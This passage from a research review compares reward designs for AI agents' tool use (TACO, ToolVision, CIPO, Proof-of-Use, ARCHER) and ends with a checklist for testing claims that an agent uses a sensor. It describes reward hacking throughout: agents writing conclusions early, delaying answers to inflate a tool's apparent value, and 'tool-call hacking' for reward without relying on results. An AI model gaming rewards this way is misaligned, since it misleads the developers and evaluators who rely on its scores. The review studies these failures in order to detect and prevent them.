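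Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, come closer to rewarding use. Just before a tool call, they make the model give the answer it would give without the tool, and they do the same once it has considered the result. Each answer scores +1 if correct, −1 if wrong and 0 if missing:

**value of the call = score of the answer after it − score of the answer before it**

| Answer before | Answer after | Type of call |
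|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Useful |
| Right | Wrong | Misleading |
| Right | Right | Redundant |
| Wrong | Wrong | Necessary but failed |

These labels resemble the four cells of a no-sensor control, but they come from a single run. Training doesn't reward redundant calls for correct answers or penalize failed calls for wrong ones, so the model isn't discouraged from trying a tool on hard questions. The last label is lenient, since some of those calls may have had no chance of helping.

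The first score needs to be subtracted. When Feng and colleagues added the two scores instead, the model learned to write its conclusion early, and both answers then repeated it. Its accuracy reward rose fastest at first but ended below that of a model trained only on correct answers. The model trained with subtraction averaged 72.0% on five benchmarks, compared with 67.5% for the one trained with addition.

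The difference could still reward the wrong things because it counts everything after the call, including any rethinking the model would have done without a useful result. This may matter, since DeepEyesV2 kept most of its gain on charts when Guo and colleagues emptied the tool results. A model could also raise its score by delaying a correct answer until after the call, which would make the tool look useful.

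*ToolVision* (2026) instead measures how much tools help on each question before reinforcement learning begins, by running the model with and without them. During training, a correct answer that used tools without any failed calls earns a bonus of 0.5 if the earlier runs clearly showed that tools help on that question, 0.2 if the evidence was weaker, and nothing otherwise. This removes the incentive to call tools on questions that don't need them, but on the remaining questions a useless call can still earn the bonus if the answer is right.

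*CIPO* (2026) also compares paired runs, but limits how much the comparison can add to the reward and describes it as a supplement rather than a causal estimate. It caps a separate bonus for using skills, because the model could otherwise call skills only for the reward.

An altered-reading test can also serve as a training reward. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies "tool-call hacking", in which a research agent earns reward for well-formed calls and correct answers although its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. Their agent must state after each search whether the results were helpful and cite the ones it used. If it says yes, the researchers replace the cited text with something unrelated and reward a fall in the model's probability of saying yes. If it says no, they insert a passage that looks relevant and reward a rise in that probability.

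Their agent answered 67.2% of questions correctly on HotpotQA and 78.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA, two sets of questions that require several facts. An earlier agent, retrained with the same tools, scored 61.7% and 67.4%. We can't credit the whole gain to the altered evidence, because the new agent also learned from examples written by GPT-5 and was also rewarded for citing its sources. The test also measures whether the model's verdict on the evidence changes, not whether its answer does, and a model could learn to recognise relevant text but still answer from memory.

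A high score on a metric is weaker evidence once the metric has served as a training reward. *ARCHER* uses the same formula for its tool reward and its reported tool score. When a problem requires the calculator, making at least one call earns 0.2 of a possible 1. A rise in that score shows that training improved the behavior it rewarded, but to find out whether the model needs its calculator, evaluators should remove the calculator or change its output. A model trained on altered evidence likewise needs a test with a different kind of alteration, such as a false number in an otherwise relevant passage.

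### Checking a claim that an agent "uses" a sensor

A paper that reports only calls or views supports the claim that an agent consults its sensor. For the stronger claim that it uses the sensor, a reader can check the following:

- **Definition:** Does "uses" mean that the agent made a call, received the right reading, or made a choice that depended on it?
- **Denominator:** Do the figures include episodes in which the agent obtained the reading and then failed?
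- **Control:** How often does the same agent succeed without the sensor, and how often would guessing succeed?
- **Other clues:** Could the prompt, the list of actions, another sensor or the tool's own code have revealed the answer?
- **Alteration:** When the researchers changed the reading to another plausible value, did the agent's choice follow it?
- **Numbers:** How many separate tasks were there, and do the intervals rule out chance?
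- **Training:** Did the developers reward tool calls, or the same metric that the paper reports?
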